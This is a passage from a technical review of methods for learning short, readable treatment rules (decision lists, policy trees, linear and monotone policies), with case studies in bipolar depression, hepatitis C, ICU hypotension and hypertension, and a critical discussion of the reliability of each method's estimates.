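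For several decisions, the method works backwards from the last one, as Q-learning does. Unlike Q-learning, it assumes at each earlier stage that patients will later follow the learned list rather than receive the best possible treatment.

The newer algorithm uses the flexible rule as a stand-in for the unwritten part of the list, which corrects a flaw in an earlier algorithm from 2015. The earlier algorithm evaluated each clause as if everyone outside it would get one fixed treatment. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which patients have one measurement, spread evenly between −2 and 2. Treatment 1 is better below 0 or above 1, and treatment 2 is better in between. Giving everyone treatment 1 produces an average outcome of 1.33. Giving treatment 1 below 0 and treatment 2 above it produces only 1.00, so the earlier algorithm rejects the cut at 0 and stops. The newer algorithm accepts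 the cut because later clauses can assign different treatments to patients above 0, and the finished list reaches 1.42.

The authors applied their method to a trial in bipolar depression. All the patients took mood stabilisers and were randomised to add bupropion, paroxetine (both antidepressants) or a placebo. On average, adding an antidepressant made little difference. The learned list for the first treatment gives bupropion to patients whose depression score is above 8.625. Of the others, patients who are not white and score 4.875 or less get paroxetine, and everyone else gets the placebo, which in practice means mood stabilisers alone.

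A psychiatrist reading this list would ask why race matters, and the paper doesn't explain. It also doesn't estimate the list's value, so readers can't tell whether following the list would be better than giving everyone mood stabilisers. Zhang and colleagues present lists like this one as hypotheses for further research.

They do report values for simulated patients, all of whom face two or more decisions. In a simulation with 400 patients, lists achieved an average outcome of 18.6, compared with 18.0 for Q-learning with random forests (a flexible method that averages many trees) and 8.4 for Q-learning with linear models. The best treatments in that simulation depend on simple thresholds, which suits lists. In another simulation, the best rule has a curved boundary that a short list can only approximate. Lists still did slightly better than random forests with 400 patients (6.94 against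 6.70) and slightly worse with 100 (6.63 against 6.70). A short rule therefore does not always perform much worse than a flexible one, possibly because it is less able to fit chance patterns in the data.

### Policy trees

A policy tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, and assigns one treatment to each final group, or leaf. Its depth is the largest number of questions asked about any patient, so a tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves. The algorithm that builds the tree chooses splits to maximise value, whereas an ordinary decision tree is built to predict outcomes.

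Athey and Wager (2017), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, begin by giving each patient a doubly robust score for each treatment:

$$\hat\Gamma_{i,a}=\hat Q(X_i,a)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=a\}}{\hat p(a\mid X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat Q(X_i,a)\big).$$

The score starts from the predicted outcome. If the patient received treatment $a$, it adds the error in that prediction, weighted by how unusual the treatment was. The average score is accurate in large samples if either the outcome model or the model of treatment probabilities is correct, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. The average can still be inaccurate if both models are wrong or if the record omits a confounder.

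Suppose a model predicts that 20% of a group of similar patients would recover without a drug, and half the group doesn't receive it. The score for "no drug" is $0.2+0.8/0.5=1.8$ for an untreated patient who recovers, −0.2 for an untreated patient who doesn't, and 0.2 for a treated patient. If 30% of untreated patients actually recover, these scores average 0.3, which corrects the model's error. Only averages over many patients are meaningful, because a single patient's score can imply something impossible, such as a 180% chance of recovery.

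The estimated value of a tree is the average score of the treatments it assigns. Write $R_k(S)$ for the best total score that a tree of depth $k$ can achieve in a set of patients $S$. With no questions left, the best choice is one treatment for the whole set:

$$R_0(S)=\max_a\sum_{i\in S}\hat\Gamma_{i,a},\qquad R_k(S)=\max_{\text{splits}}\big[R_{k-1}(S_{\text{left}})+R_{k-1}(S_{\text{right}})\big].$$

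The search tries every variable and threshold as the first split, finds the best smaller tree on each side, and keeps the best combination. This guarantees the highest-scoring tree of the chosen depth.

A greedy search is much quicker. It picks the split that helps most by itself, fixes it, and then moves down a level. Suppose the records in the drug example also include a blood test that is positive in half of each group. The gains from giving A instead of B divide like this:

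| Group | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, normal kidneys | +12 | +4 |
| Younger, impaired kidneys | −2 | −3 |
| Older, normal kidneys | −1 | −5 |
| Older, impaired kidneys | +3 | +1 |
| All patients | +12 | −3 |

The test never changes which drug is better for a patient once age and kidney function are known. But as a single split it gains 12 good outcomes, more than age (11) or kidney function (10), so a greedy search puts it at the top of the tree. With one level left, no split improves on giving A to everyone who tests positive, and the best split among those who test negative adds one good outcome, so the greedy tree gains 13 in total. An exhaustive search finds the tree that splits on age and kidney function, which gains 20.

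Exhaustive search becomes slow as the number of patients, variables and tree levels increases. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues, 2025) presents fastpolicytree, a faster program that finds trees with the same estimated value as those from policytree, the standard software. It saves time mainly by skipping splits that cannot beat the best tree found so far. When a threshold moves a little, only a few patients move to the other side of the split, so the total score can rise by at most the sum of the gaps between those patients' highest and lowest scores. The program skips the new threshold if that rise would be too small. It also stores the best tree for each group of patients, because different orders of questions often lead to the same group.

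For 10,000 simulated patients with 60 yes-or-no variables and two treatments, the new program cut the time to find a tree of depth 3 from 41 minutes to 5.5 seconds, about 450 times faster. The gain was smaller with continuous variables because they have many more possible thresholds. With 2,000 patients, ten continuous variables and three treatments, the time fell from 12 hours to 14 minutes. The old software took less than four seconds for the same task at depth 2, so the new program is useful mainly for deeper trees, larger datasets and repeated fitting.

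### Linear scores, rule sets and the cost of tests

Lists and trees handle thresholds and reversals well, but they are clumsy when many measurements each shift the benefit a little. A sparse linear rule suits that situation better. It multiplies a few measurements by weights, adds them up and recommends treatment if the total is above zero:

$$d(x)=\mathbf 1\{\eta_0+\eta_1x_1+\dots+\eta_px_p>0\},\qquad\text{with most }\eta_j=0.$$

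Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating optimal interpretable individualized treatment regimes from a classification perspective*, learn the weights by treating the choice of drug as a classification problem. They estimate which treatment is better for each patient and by how much, then look for the linear rule with the smallest total error, counting a mistake more heavily if the patient had more to gain. This can work even when the size of the benefit is a complicated function of the measurements, because the rule only has to identify the better treatment.

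To keep the rule short, they use the adaptive LASSO, which penalizes every non-zero weight. It penalizes variables that looked weak in a first estimate more heavily and sets many of their weights to exactly zero. In simulations, it selected the right variables more often than the other penalties they tried, and its rules had higher values than those from two flexible methods. Leaving out irrelevant variables can also make a rule more accurate. *Variable selection for estimating optimal treatment regimes with multiple treatments* simulated 500 patients with ten variables and three treatments, and selection reduced the share of wrong recommendations from 10.6% to 8.7%.

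Linear rules have three drawbacks for clinicians. Few people can do the sum in their heads, so the rule usually needs a points chart or a calculator. Clinicians can easily misread the score as the probability that treatment will help, when only its sign has a direct meaning. A linear rule also can't express a reversal unless the analyst adds a term for it. In the drug example, no pair of weights on age and kidney function gives A to both groups who benefit and B to the other two, so the best linear rule gains 16.

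When there are several separate reasons to treat, a rule set may be the shortest form. It joins conditions with "and" and "or", as in "give A if (younger and normal kidneys) or (older and impaired kidneys)". The rules in a set can use different variables, whereas every path through a tree has to begin with the same question. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) gives an example with two rules of three conditions each, which would require a tree of depth 4. A tree that deep can have 16 leaves, so a search that allows it also allows many trees that are too large to read easily.

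Chiu's algorithm limits the length of each rule and the total number of conditions. It also has a setting that balances the size of the treated group against the average benefit within it. Chiu warns that searches for small groups with very large benefits are prone to overfitting, so the benefit may disappear in new patients. Rule sets of this kind give a yes-or-no answer, so they are better suited to deciding whether to treat a patient than to choosing among several drugs.

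None of these methods counts the burden of obtaining the measurements. Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, learn decision lists that maximise

$$\lambda_1(\text{average outcome})-\lambda_2(\text{average cost of tests})-\lambda_3(\text{average cost of treatment}).$$

A patient incurs the cost of every measurement in the clause that applies and in the clauses above it, so the search tends to put cheaper measurements first. The list for asthma chooses between quick-relief treatment and more intensive treatment such as controller drugs. Every patient needs spirometry, a breathing test, because it appears in the first clause. The methacholine test, in which the patient inhales a substance that can narrow the airways, appears only in the fifth clause, so patients who match one of the first four don't need it.

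This approach fits decisions that depend on expensive, slow or unpleasant tests. The weights $\lambda$ are hard to set because someone has to decide how much discomfort or money a better outcome is worth. If every measurement is already in the record, an ordinary list or tree is simpler.

### Depth, permitted variables and round numbers

Analysts usually choose a tree's depth by cross-validation. *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (2023) divides the patients into several parts, learns a tree from all but one part, measures its value in the part left out, and averages the results. In Athey and Wager's example, trees of depth 2 did markedly better than trees of depth 1. They point out that this evaluates the procedure for learning trees rather than any single tree, since each part of the data produces a different tree. A tree that goes into a guideline still needs to be tested in patients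 whose data were not used to choose it.

The tree can use a small subset of the variables in the models behind it. *Policy Learning with the polle package* (2022) describes software in which the outcome model uses a patient's full history while the tree may split only on variables the analyst names. This is important with health records because the models need every available confounder, including awkward ones such as how often a patient missed appointments, but a clinician should have to look up only a few reliable facts.

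Excluding a variable from a tree for ethical reasons may not be enough, because other variables can carry the same information. If a tree excludes race but uses postcode, for example, it may still treat racial groups differently. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) address this by adjusting the permitted variables to remove their association with the sensitive one, learning a tree, and translating its thresholds back into the original units. In Swiss data on programmes for unemployed people, this reduced average employment only slightly. The loss could be larger in medicine, where age and sex can affect how well a drug works.

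Learned thresholds are often more precise than the data can support, such as a cut-off of 8.625 for bupropion when 8.5 or 9 would do. Analysts can round the thresholds afterwards and recalculate the rule's value, or allow only round numbers from the start, which also speeds up the search. A coarser search may lose very little. When Cussens and colleagues had policytree skip most of the possible thresholds, its estimated values differed from the exact ones by only 0.003 to 0.005 with 1,000 simulated patients, on an outcome that varied by more than 1 between patients. With 10,000 patients the difference was too small to show. Rounding does more harm when many patients lie near the cut-off or the benefit changes steeply there, so its effect is worth checking each time.

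### Splits that change with the sample

A tree can look authoritative even when chance largely determined its first question. Athey and Wager learned ten one-question trees for assigning people to a welfare-to-work programme, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Six of the trees assigned high-school graduates to the programme, as did the tree learned from the full data. The other four assigned people with children. Any two of the ten trees were learned from mostly the same data, so trees learned from fresh samples would probably disagree more.

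The drug example shows why this happens. The rule based on age alone produces one more good outcome per 1,000 patients than the rule based on kidney function alone. Suppose investigators randomise 1,000 patients evenly between the drugs, and about half the patients do well on either. The estimated difference between the two rules would then have a standard error of about 20 good outcomes per 1,000, so the trial would identify the better rule only slightly more often than half the time. Even the full rule produces only 11 more good outcomes per 1,000 than giving everyone A, which is about half a standard error. A trial large enough to compare two drugs on average is often far too small to show which patients should get which drug.

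Resampling reveals the problem. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, allowing repeats, and carries out the whole procedure again, including the estimation of scores. After a hundred or more repetitions, the analyst can see how often each variable comes first, how far the thresholds move and how many patients get a different recommendation. A hundred repetitions of the 12-hour search would take 50 days, or about one day with the faster fastpolicytree software.

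The share of patients whose recommendation changes is the most useful of these figures. If two variables keep replacing each other in the rule but most patients get the same recommendation, the variables probably carry similar information, and the rule can use whichever is easier to measure. If many recommendations change, the data do not show which treatment is better for those patients, and the rule should list either as acceptable. Requiring a minimum number of patients in each leaf also helps keep the rule stable. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, which fits trees to imitate a complex model of heart failure treatment, sets the minimum at 5% of the sample to avoid unstable splits.

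Resampling can't detect a bias that affects every sample in the same way, such as bias from an unmeasured confounder. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) learned a depth-2 tree for assigning children to Head Start, an American preschool programme. The tree assigned no one to the programme when the analysis assumed that the data included every confounder, but it assigned a disadvantaged group when the analysis allowed for a plausible amount of hidden confounding. A rule learned from health records should go through this kind of sensitivity analysis too.

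### Hepatitis C in people with HIV

*Policy Learning With Observational Data* (Langevin, 2026) describes a sensible analysis of hepatitis C treatment that still produced an unhelpful decision tree. The data came from a Canadian cohort of people who had both HIV and hepatitis C. Three antiviral drugs were available, sold as Harvoni, Epclusa and Mavyret, and Canadian guidelines did not give separate advice for people with both infections. The 1,232 observations included 332 of Harvoni, 345 of Epclusa, 68 of Mavyret and 487 of no treatment. The outcome was cure, meaning no detectable virus after treatment or after the body had cleared the infection unaided.

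Langevin first sorted the patients into four groups using 146 variables and a version of k-means, the clustering method used to define the AI Clinician's states. Within each group, a simple regression estimated how much each drug raised the chance of cure. One group of 118 patients had about an 80% chance of clearing the virus without treatment. When cost was ignored, the best choice was Mavyret for this group and Harvoni for everyone else.

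A clinician can't place a patient in a group using 146 variables, so Langevin fitted a decision tree to predict the group from blood tests and a scan of liver stiffness. The smallest tree that could identify all four groups was 7 levels deep and had 25 leaves. It put 19.7% of patients in the wrong group. Adding two more levels reduced this error rate only to 17.4%.

This tree is not usefully readable, and it makes its errors where they do the most harm. It was built to predict group membership, so it treats all misclassifications as equally bad, even though confusing two groups that should both get Harvoni is harmless and missing the group that should get Mavyret is not. When cost is ignored, the tree recommends Mavyret for two patients, compared with 118 under the original groups, and Harvoni for all the others, which is practically the same as the one-sentence rule "give everyone Harvoni".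 By Langevin's estimates, using the tree instead of the groups would cost an extra CAN$3.13 million and lead to about 12 fewer cures.

The study's main result is that using the rule based on all 146 variables to reallocate drugs among treated patients could have saved CAN$2.5–4.5 million and slightly increased the number of cures. The tree improved on doctors' choices in both cost and cures only when the analysis allowed for patients who did not complete treatment, and only if the health system was willing to pay between CAN$910 and CAN$925 for each percentage point added to a patient's chance of cure. All these figures depend on the estimated groups and drug effects being correct, and they come from the same patients used to learn the rules, so they are probably optimistic.

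A policy tree would have optimized value directly, but Langevin argues against the doubly robust scores it needs. With a standard flexible method, the scores implied that every patient who had cleared the virus unaided would have been worse off with any of the drugs, which is very unlikely. As the calculation with the 20% recovery rate shows, this happens because an untreated patient who recovers gets a very high score for no treatment. That is a good reason not to use individual scores to choose each patient's treatment, but a weaker objection to a shallow tree, which averages the scores over everyone in a leaf. Langevin's other concern, that both models behind the scores may be wrong when there are many variables and doctors' reasons for their treatment choices are unknown, is harder to answer. There are also only 68 observations of Mavyret, so a small leaf might contain almost nobody who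 took it.

The most useful finding may be that one group of patients often recovers without treatment, since a short rule for recognising them could spare some of them an expensive drug. But waiting has risks, because an untreated infection can last for months and spread to other people. Doctors would also need to recognise these patients when deciding whether to treat, and the 25-leaf tree identifies hardly any of them.

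## Learning short rules for treatment that changes over time

Doctors usually choose a hepatitis C drug once. In intensive care, or when treating high blood pressure, they face the same choice repeatedly, and a rule that covers every occasion soon becomes too long to read. Decision lists can handle a few decisions in turn, but a separate list for each of 72 hourly decisions would not be useful. Two other methods keep the advice manageable. One gives advice only where clinicians disagree and leaves everything else to usual care. The other gives advice everywhere but, as clinicians would expect, never recommends less treatment for sicker patients than for less sick ones.

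### Advice only where clinicians disagree

Doctors in intensive care often disagree about whether to treat low blood pressure (hypotension) with fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule for this decision, learned from 15,653 intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital. In every stay, mean arterial pressure had fallen below 65 mmHg at least three times. The researchers divided the first 72 hours into one-hour steps and recorded 123 variables at each step. The three-quarters of stays used for learning contained 102,844 time points with pressure below 65 mmHg, which the method reduced to 19 situations.

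1. Learn which patients are alike. A random forest picked the 20 variables that best predicted which treatment doctors gave, and clinicians added others they considered important. A second model learned a weight for each variable, again by predicting doctors' choices. The similarity of two patients is $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert w\odot x-w\odot x'\rVert^2)$, where $w\odot x$ means each measurement multiplied by its weight. Identical patients score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they differ on measurements that matter to doctors.
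2. Find the disagreements. Patients with a similarity of at least 0.95 are neighbours. A treatment is an option for a patient if at least 20 neighbours received it, and a moment with two or more options is a decision point.
3. Group the decision points into decision regions. The algorithm starts with one large group and keeps splitting it. It splits any group in which patients on different treatments differ by more than one standard deviation in the average of some variable. It also splits groups that patients often leave and re-enter within three steps, because a policy could exploit such loops to put off death indefinitely.
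4. Build a small decision process and solve it. Consecutive hours in one region count as a single visit, and hours outside the regions drop out. The team counted how often each treatment in each region led to every other region, to survival or to death. They then solved for the best treatment in each region, much as the AI Clinician's developers did with 750 states.

Splitting groups in which treated and untreated patients differ is a sensible defence against confounding, but a limit of one standard deviation still allows large differences. Within a region that meets this limit, patients on vasopressors could have lactate levels 0.9 standard deviations higher than untreated patients. Merging hours into visits also introduces distortion. A patient who gets fluids and, hours later, vasopressors during the same visit counts as having received both, so long visits are more likely to be labelled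 as including both treatments.

The result is a one-page table with 19 rows, each giving a region's average measurements and one of four treatments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such recommendations could, after validation, become guidelines that need no computer at the bedside. That seems optimistic, because the regions, like the AI Clinician's states, are clusters that a clinician can't easily look up. But 19 regions are few enough for experts to discuss one by one, unlike the AI Clinician's 750 states. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that experts could not review this way either, because it contains no short rule. It combines three models and offers plots of the most heavily weighted variables and explanations written by a language model.

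### What the estimates are worth

Zhang and colleagues solved the decision process for three different goals. One policy earned a reward only if the patient was alive after 30 days. Another lost points at each visit according to the death rate for that region and treatment. The third lost points at each visit according to how low the blood pressure was, and lost a further point for death. Off-policy evaluation on the stays held out for testing gave these estimates:

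| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Goal: survival at 30 days | −0.30 | 705 |
| Goal: low probability of death | −0.48 | 785 |
| Goal: higher blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |

These effective sample sizes are very large for a policy with repeated decisions. Earlier attempts to learn hypotension treatment from the same data reached a few hundred at most. The improvement comes mainly from multiplying the weights only over visits to decision regions instead of over every hour, and from limiting the policy to treatments that doctors often gave to similar patients. Part of the improvement is artificial, though, because the team capped the largest weights, which makes any set of weights more even.

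Differences in severity that remain within a region can also cause confounding, even when the effective sample size is large. The score combines blood pressure and death, so a rise from −0.67 to −0.30 cannot be converted into a number of lives saved.

The results also changed with the design. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version with 33 regions, in which the policy that aimed at survival gained only 0.17 over current practice. The team then added variables and restricted the data to pressures below 65, partly on clinicians' advice. They took the larger gain of 0.37 as a sign that the advice had improved the policy. It may have, but the restriction also changed which moments were evaluated, so the two gains are hard to compare.

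Members of the same research group later called the 2022 method a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) replace it with a stricter test. Their policy recommends a treatment only if at least $N$ similar records include it and the average outcome in those records is at least as good as the average for all similar patients. Otherwise it defers to the clinician. With $N=50$, the policy deferred more than 95% of the time in the hypotension data, so a doctor would have very few recommendations to review.

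They also prove a limit on how much worse than current practice the policy can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is no more than

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{M}{\delta}}+3\epsilon .$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $M$ measures how wide a range the well-observed cases cover, and $\epsilon$ is the error from treating similar patients as identical. For hypotension the limit is too loose to be useful. With $N=50$, 95% confidence and $\gamma=0.9$, the first term is at least 1.7 times $V_{\max}$, which is more than any policy could lose, and a higher $\gamma$ makes the limit even looser. The proof also assumes that the recorded outcomes reflect the effects of treatment, so it covers chance error but not confounding. In practice, the policy's safety comes from giving advice only rarely.

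### Recommendations that clinicians doubted

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 19 regions and found that much of the advice made clinical sense. The learned policies favoured vasopressors, with or without fluids, in seven or eight regions, while the doctors favoured them in ten. This fits recent evidence that intensive-care patients often get too much fluid and a wider trend towards less aggressive treatment.

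In region 2, the recommended treatment depends on the policy's goal. Patients in this region have borderline low blood pressure, but their other measurements, including lactate and urine output, are reassuring. The policy designed to raise blood pressure recommends vasopressors, as most doctors do. The two designed to prevent death recommend no treatment. A clinician comparing the three policies can ask whether doctors give vasopressors because these patients need them or only because the blood pressure reading is low.

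The learned policies are more worrying in regions 6 and 7, where they tend to recommend both fluid and vasopressors, as if earlier doses hardly mattered. Patients in region 6 have already received a lot of both and need extra oxygen, so doctors hesitate to give more fluid, which might collect in the lungs. Patients in region 7 are already on high doses of vasopressors.

The strangest advice is to give no treatment in regions 17 and 18, where blood pressure is lowest and lactate is high. Both the policy that aims for higher blood pressure and the one that aims for a low probability of death recommend this, while doctors' choices were split. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be beyond help, so treatment makes little difference. If so, the table should show a tie instead of a recommendation. Futility is also a poor explanation for the blood-pressure policy's advice, because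 vasopressors raise blood pressure in most patients, whether or not they survive.

The team looked for doctors' reasons in the progress notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the one recommended. The notes contained plans, such as weaning the vasopressor "as tolerated", but no explanation of particular choices. Finding out why doctors depart from such a rule will probably require asking them when they make the decision.

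### Putting treatment in the order clinicians expect

"Give the sickest patients nothing" is the kind of advice that an analyst can rule out in advance. Suppose that health states run from mildest to most severe and treatments from weakest to strongest. A policy $\pi$ is monotone if

$$\pi(s)\le\pi(s')\quad\text{whenever } s\le s',$$

so a sicker patient never gets weaker treatment.

A strict order is often hard to defend. Few doctors would insist that one blood-pressure drug is stronger than another in every patient. A class-ordered monotone policy requires an order only between groups. If $\Theta(s)$ is the class of a health state and $\Psi(a)$ the class of a treatment, the condition is

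$$\Psi(\pi(s))\le\Psi(\pi(s'))\quad\text{whenever } \Theta(s)<\Theta(s').$$

If treatments are classed by the number of drugs, a doctor may switch a patient to a different drug after a stroke but may not reduce the number of drugs.

The best monotone policy, unlike the best unrestricted one, can depend on how many patients start in each state. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2024) prove this with a five-state example in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*. In a simpler, invented example, mildly ill patients do 3 points better on two drugs than on one, while severely ill patients do 2 points better on one drug than on two. The best unrestricted policy gives two drugs to the mildly ill and one to the severely ill. A monotone policy can't give the severely ill fewer drugs, so the best it can do is treat everyone alike. If half the patients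 are mildly ill, giving everyone two drugs loses an average of 1 point per patient compared with the unrestricted policy, and giving everyone one drug loses 1.5. If only a fifth are mildly ill, the losses are 1.6 points with two drugs and 0.6 with one, so giving everyone one drug becomes the better choice.

They also define what the restriction costs. Write $J^{\pi}(\alpha)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ when patients start in the mix $\alpha$, $\pi^*$ for the best policy of any kind, and $\Pi_I$ for the set of policies that count as interpretable. The price of interpretability is

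$$PI(\Pi_I)=J^{\pi^*}(\alpha)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_I}J^{\pi}(\alpha).$$

In the invented example, restricting which policies are permitted loses 1 point per patient with an even mix and nothing if everyone is mildly ill. This loss can never be negative. It also can't rise when the set of permitted policies grows, so it is no larger for class-ordered policies than for monotone ones, as long as the classes respect the strict order.

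Finding the best monotone policy is harder than solving an ordinary decision process, because the choice in one state limits the choices in others. With six health states and 196 treatments, about 85 billion of the 57 trillion possible policies for a single year are monotone. Garcia and colleagues use integer programming, which searches these policies without listing every one. They give each pair of state and treatment a yes-or-no variable and write the required order as constraints on those variables.

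### Blood-pressure drugs for 66.5 million people

Garcia and colleagues applied the method to high blood pressure. They used 4,590 survey records that represent 66.5 million Black and white Americans aged 40 to 60 with no history of heart attack or stroke. For each person, they simulated ten yearly decisions among 196 combinations of up to five drugs. The six health states for living patients range from healthy to a history of both heart attack and stroke. They measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs; one QALY is a year in full health) and subtracted about 0.002 QALYs a year for each drug to account for side effects and inconvenience.

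Compared with the 2017 US guidelines, the optimal policy saved 3,262 QALYs per 100,000 people. The best class-ordered and monotone policies both saved about 3,246, so requiring interpretability lost between 15 and 16 QALYs per 100,000 people, or less than an hour and a half of healthy life per person. The gain over the guidelines was about 12 days per person.

The 12-day gain is much less certain than the small difference between the optimal and monotone policies. When the results are weighted by group size, about a third of the gain comes from people with elevated blood pressure, whom the guidelines leave untreated. More than half comes from people with stage 1 hypertension (a systolic pressure of 130–139 or a diastolic pressure of 80–89), whom the guidelines treat with drugs only if their ten-year risk is above 10%. The gain therefore depends on whether drugs help people at fairly low risk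 as much as they do in the model. Errors in the modelled benefit affect both policies similarly and largely cancel out in the difference between them.

The optimal policy sometimes recommends treatment that doctors would not expect. For a 45-year-old non-smoker with stage 1 hypertension and no diabetes, it prescribes one drug in the last year of the plan if the patient is still healthy, and none if the patient has had a heart attack or stroke. A healthy patient has many good years to protect, so a small reduction in risk is worth the drug's side effects. After a heart attack or stroke, the remaining years are fewer and of lower quality, so in the model further treatment usually adds less than the 0.002 QALYs lost to side effects. The monotone policy keeps the patient on the drug in every state, which loses less than 0.0001 QALYs, or under an hour of healthy life, compared with the optimal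 policy.

For a similar patient with stage 2 hypertension, the optimal policy switches from a beta-blocker to an ACE inhibitor after a stroke, because the ACE inhibitor has slightly fewer side effects. The class-ordered policy allows this switch because the number of drugs stays the same, but the monotone policy forbids it because the ACE inhibitor lowers risk a little less.

### Is readability cheap?

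The estimated loss from using readable rules is small, at 15 QALYs per 100,000 people, but the sensitivity analyses are a reason for caution. They exclude 13 million people whose calculations took more than an hour in at least one scenario, which raises the base-case loss to about 18 QALYs per 100,000.

| Assumption | Price, class-ordered | Price, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: everyone starts healthy | 18.3 | 18.3 |
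| Order of health states reversed | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| Drugs ordered by effect on diastolic pressure | 19.6 | 71.5 |
| 99% of weight spread evenly over health states in the first year | 92.0 | 98.3 |
| Weight spread evenly over all health states and years | 121.4 | 129.1 |

The healthy life lost to the required order rises about sevenfold when patients start spread evenly across all health states instead of all starting healthy. In the base case, most simulated people never have a heart attack or stroke, so the order seldom affects their treatment. An even spread is unrealistic, because it would include as many people who have had both a heart attack and a stroke as healthy people. But a cardiologist's patients are much closer to it than the survey population, which excluded anyone with such a history. Even the largest loss is about 11 hours of healthy life per person.

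Reversing the order of severity hardly changed the performance lost by restricting the policy, even though the reversed order forbids giving sicker patients more treatment. This is probably because Garcia and colleagues also require that treatment never decreases from one year to the next, whatever happens to the patient. That requirement alone prevents the policy from stopping a drug after a heart attack, so it may account for much of the loss under both orders. If so, the study mainly shows that keeping patients on the same number of drugs sacrifices little performance.

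The short rule also loses little because the drugs are so similar. In the model, each drug reduces quality-adjusted life by 0.0020 to 0.0022 QALYs a year, and the benefits are similar too, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. In the previous section's example of drugs A and B, where the better drug changed from group to group, the best one-question rule lost nearly half of the possible gain. For cancer drugs or blood thinners, where a poor choice can be fatal, a short rule could lose much more than it does for blood-pressure drugs.

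The study also doesn't measure how much benefit is lost by using a short rule. Each of the 4,590 people has a separate plan, computed from their age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors. A doctor can easily follow "one drug, whatever happens", but can't work out without software why this patient gets one drug and the next gets two. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge this when they distinguish their policies from inherently explainable ones. They measure the benefit lost when advice has to follow an order that doctors find natural, and using a single readable rule for the whole population could lose considerably more.

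All the outcomes are simulated, too, and the same model chose the policies and scored them. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) ask how much uncertainty in forecasts of blood pressure and cholesterol matters. They offer a set of treatments instead of one, and require that no sequence of choices from the sets loses more than 0.03 QALYs under any plausible forecast. They could offer alternatives to 93.6% of the 32 million adults who had more than one permissible treatment. When they built the sets without allowing for uncertain forecasts, only 0.2% met the limit.

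A limit of 0.03 QALYs is lenient, as it nearly equals the average gain over the guidelines in the earlier study. The worst choices within the sets lost 0.0067 QALYs on average, which is still about 40 times the 0.00016 QALYs lost by using a monotone policy in the same model. If acceptable treatments can differ by this much, a doctor has little reason to prefer an odd-looking optimal policy to a readable monotone one.

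### Error or discovery?

A surprising recommendation may come from a fault in the data or the model, or from something doctors have missed. Unusually, the source of the advice to treat less after a heart attack is fairly clear. The model takes its drug effects from published trials rather than from doctors' past choices, so the heavier treatment of sicker patients cannot bias it in the usual way. The advice follows from the model's goal. If the goal were to prevent as many heart attacks and strokes as possible, regardless of side effects, the policy might prescribe the maximum dose. A doctor who disagrees with the advice is disputing either the 0.002 QALYs the model subtracts for a daily pill or the benefit it assumes from treatment after an event.

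The advice to leave the sickest hypotensive patients untreated is harder to trust, because confounding could easily produce it. For example, a region might contain 100 moderately ill and 100 severely ill patients. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 15% to 10% for the moderately ill and from 55% to 50% for the severely ill. If doctors treat 20 of the moderately ill and 80 of the severely ill, 42% of treated patients die, compared with 23% of untreated patients. A policy learned from this region would therefore withhold a treatment that helps everyone.

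In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found this bias in policies learned from 21,189 sepsis stays. Ordinary clustering put patients with and without septic shock into the same states, although doctors gave those in shock much higher doses of vasopressor. The team reduced the bias by giving more weight to measurements that track treatment and outcome before clustering. Zhang and colleagues' similarity measure does something close to this, since it learns its weights by predicting treatment. Neither method can separate patients by facts that nobody recorded.

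The rewards in the hypotension study could also explain why two policies recommend no treatment in regions 17 and 18. Both policies lose points at every visit to a region, so a long illness can score lower than a quick death. With the blood-pressure goal, a patient who survives after three visits at −0.5 each scores about −1.5, while one who dies immediately scores −1. The survival-only policy has no such incentive, and Zhang and colleagues don't name it among those that withhold treatment there. Nobody has shown that the reward caused the advice, but the team could test this by solving the same small decision process with a reward that doesn't accumulate.

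Other surprising recommendations come from too few cases. In Ji and colleagues' replica of the AI Clinician, one state occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often gave very little fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a substantial dose of vasopressor, which doctors had chosen six times. One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, had shown signs of fluid in the lungs and was receiving drugs to remove it. The hypotension method's requirement for 20 neighbours would probably have blocked this recommendation.

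Forcing a policy into the expected order removes some errors of this kind, but it would remove a real discovery just as readily. It can also distort the price of interpretability, which compares two policies inside one model. If withholding treatment from the sickest patients wrongly scores better in that model, treating them will count as a loss, even though real patients would benefit. Analysts should therefore also solve the unrestricted problem and have clinicians examine where the two policies differ.

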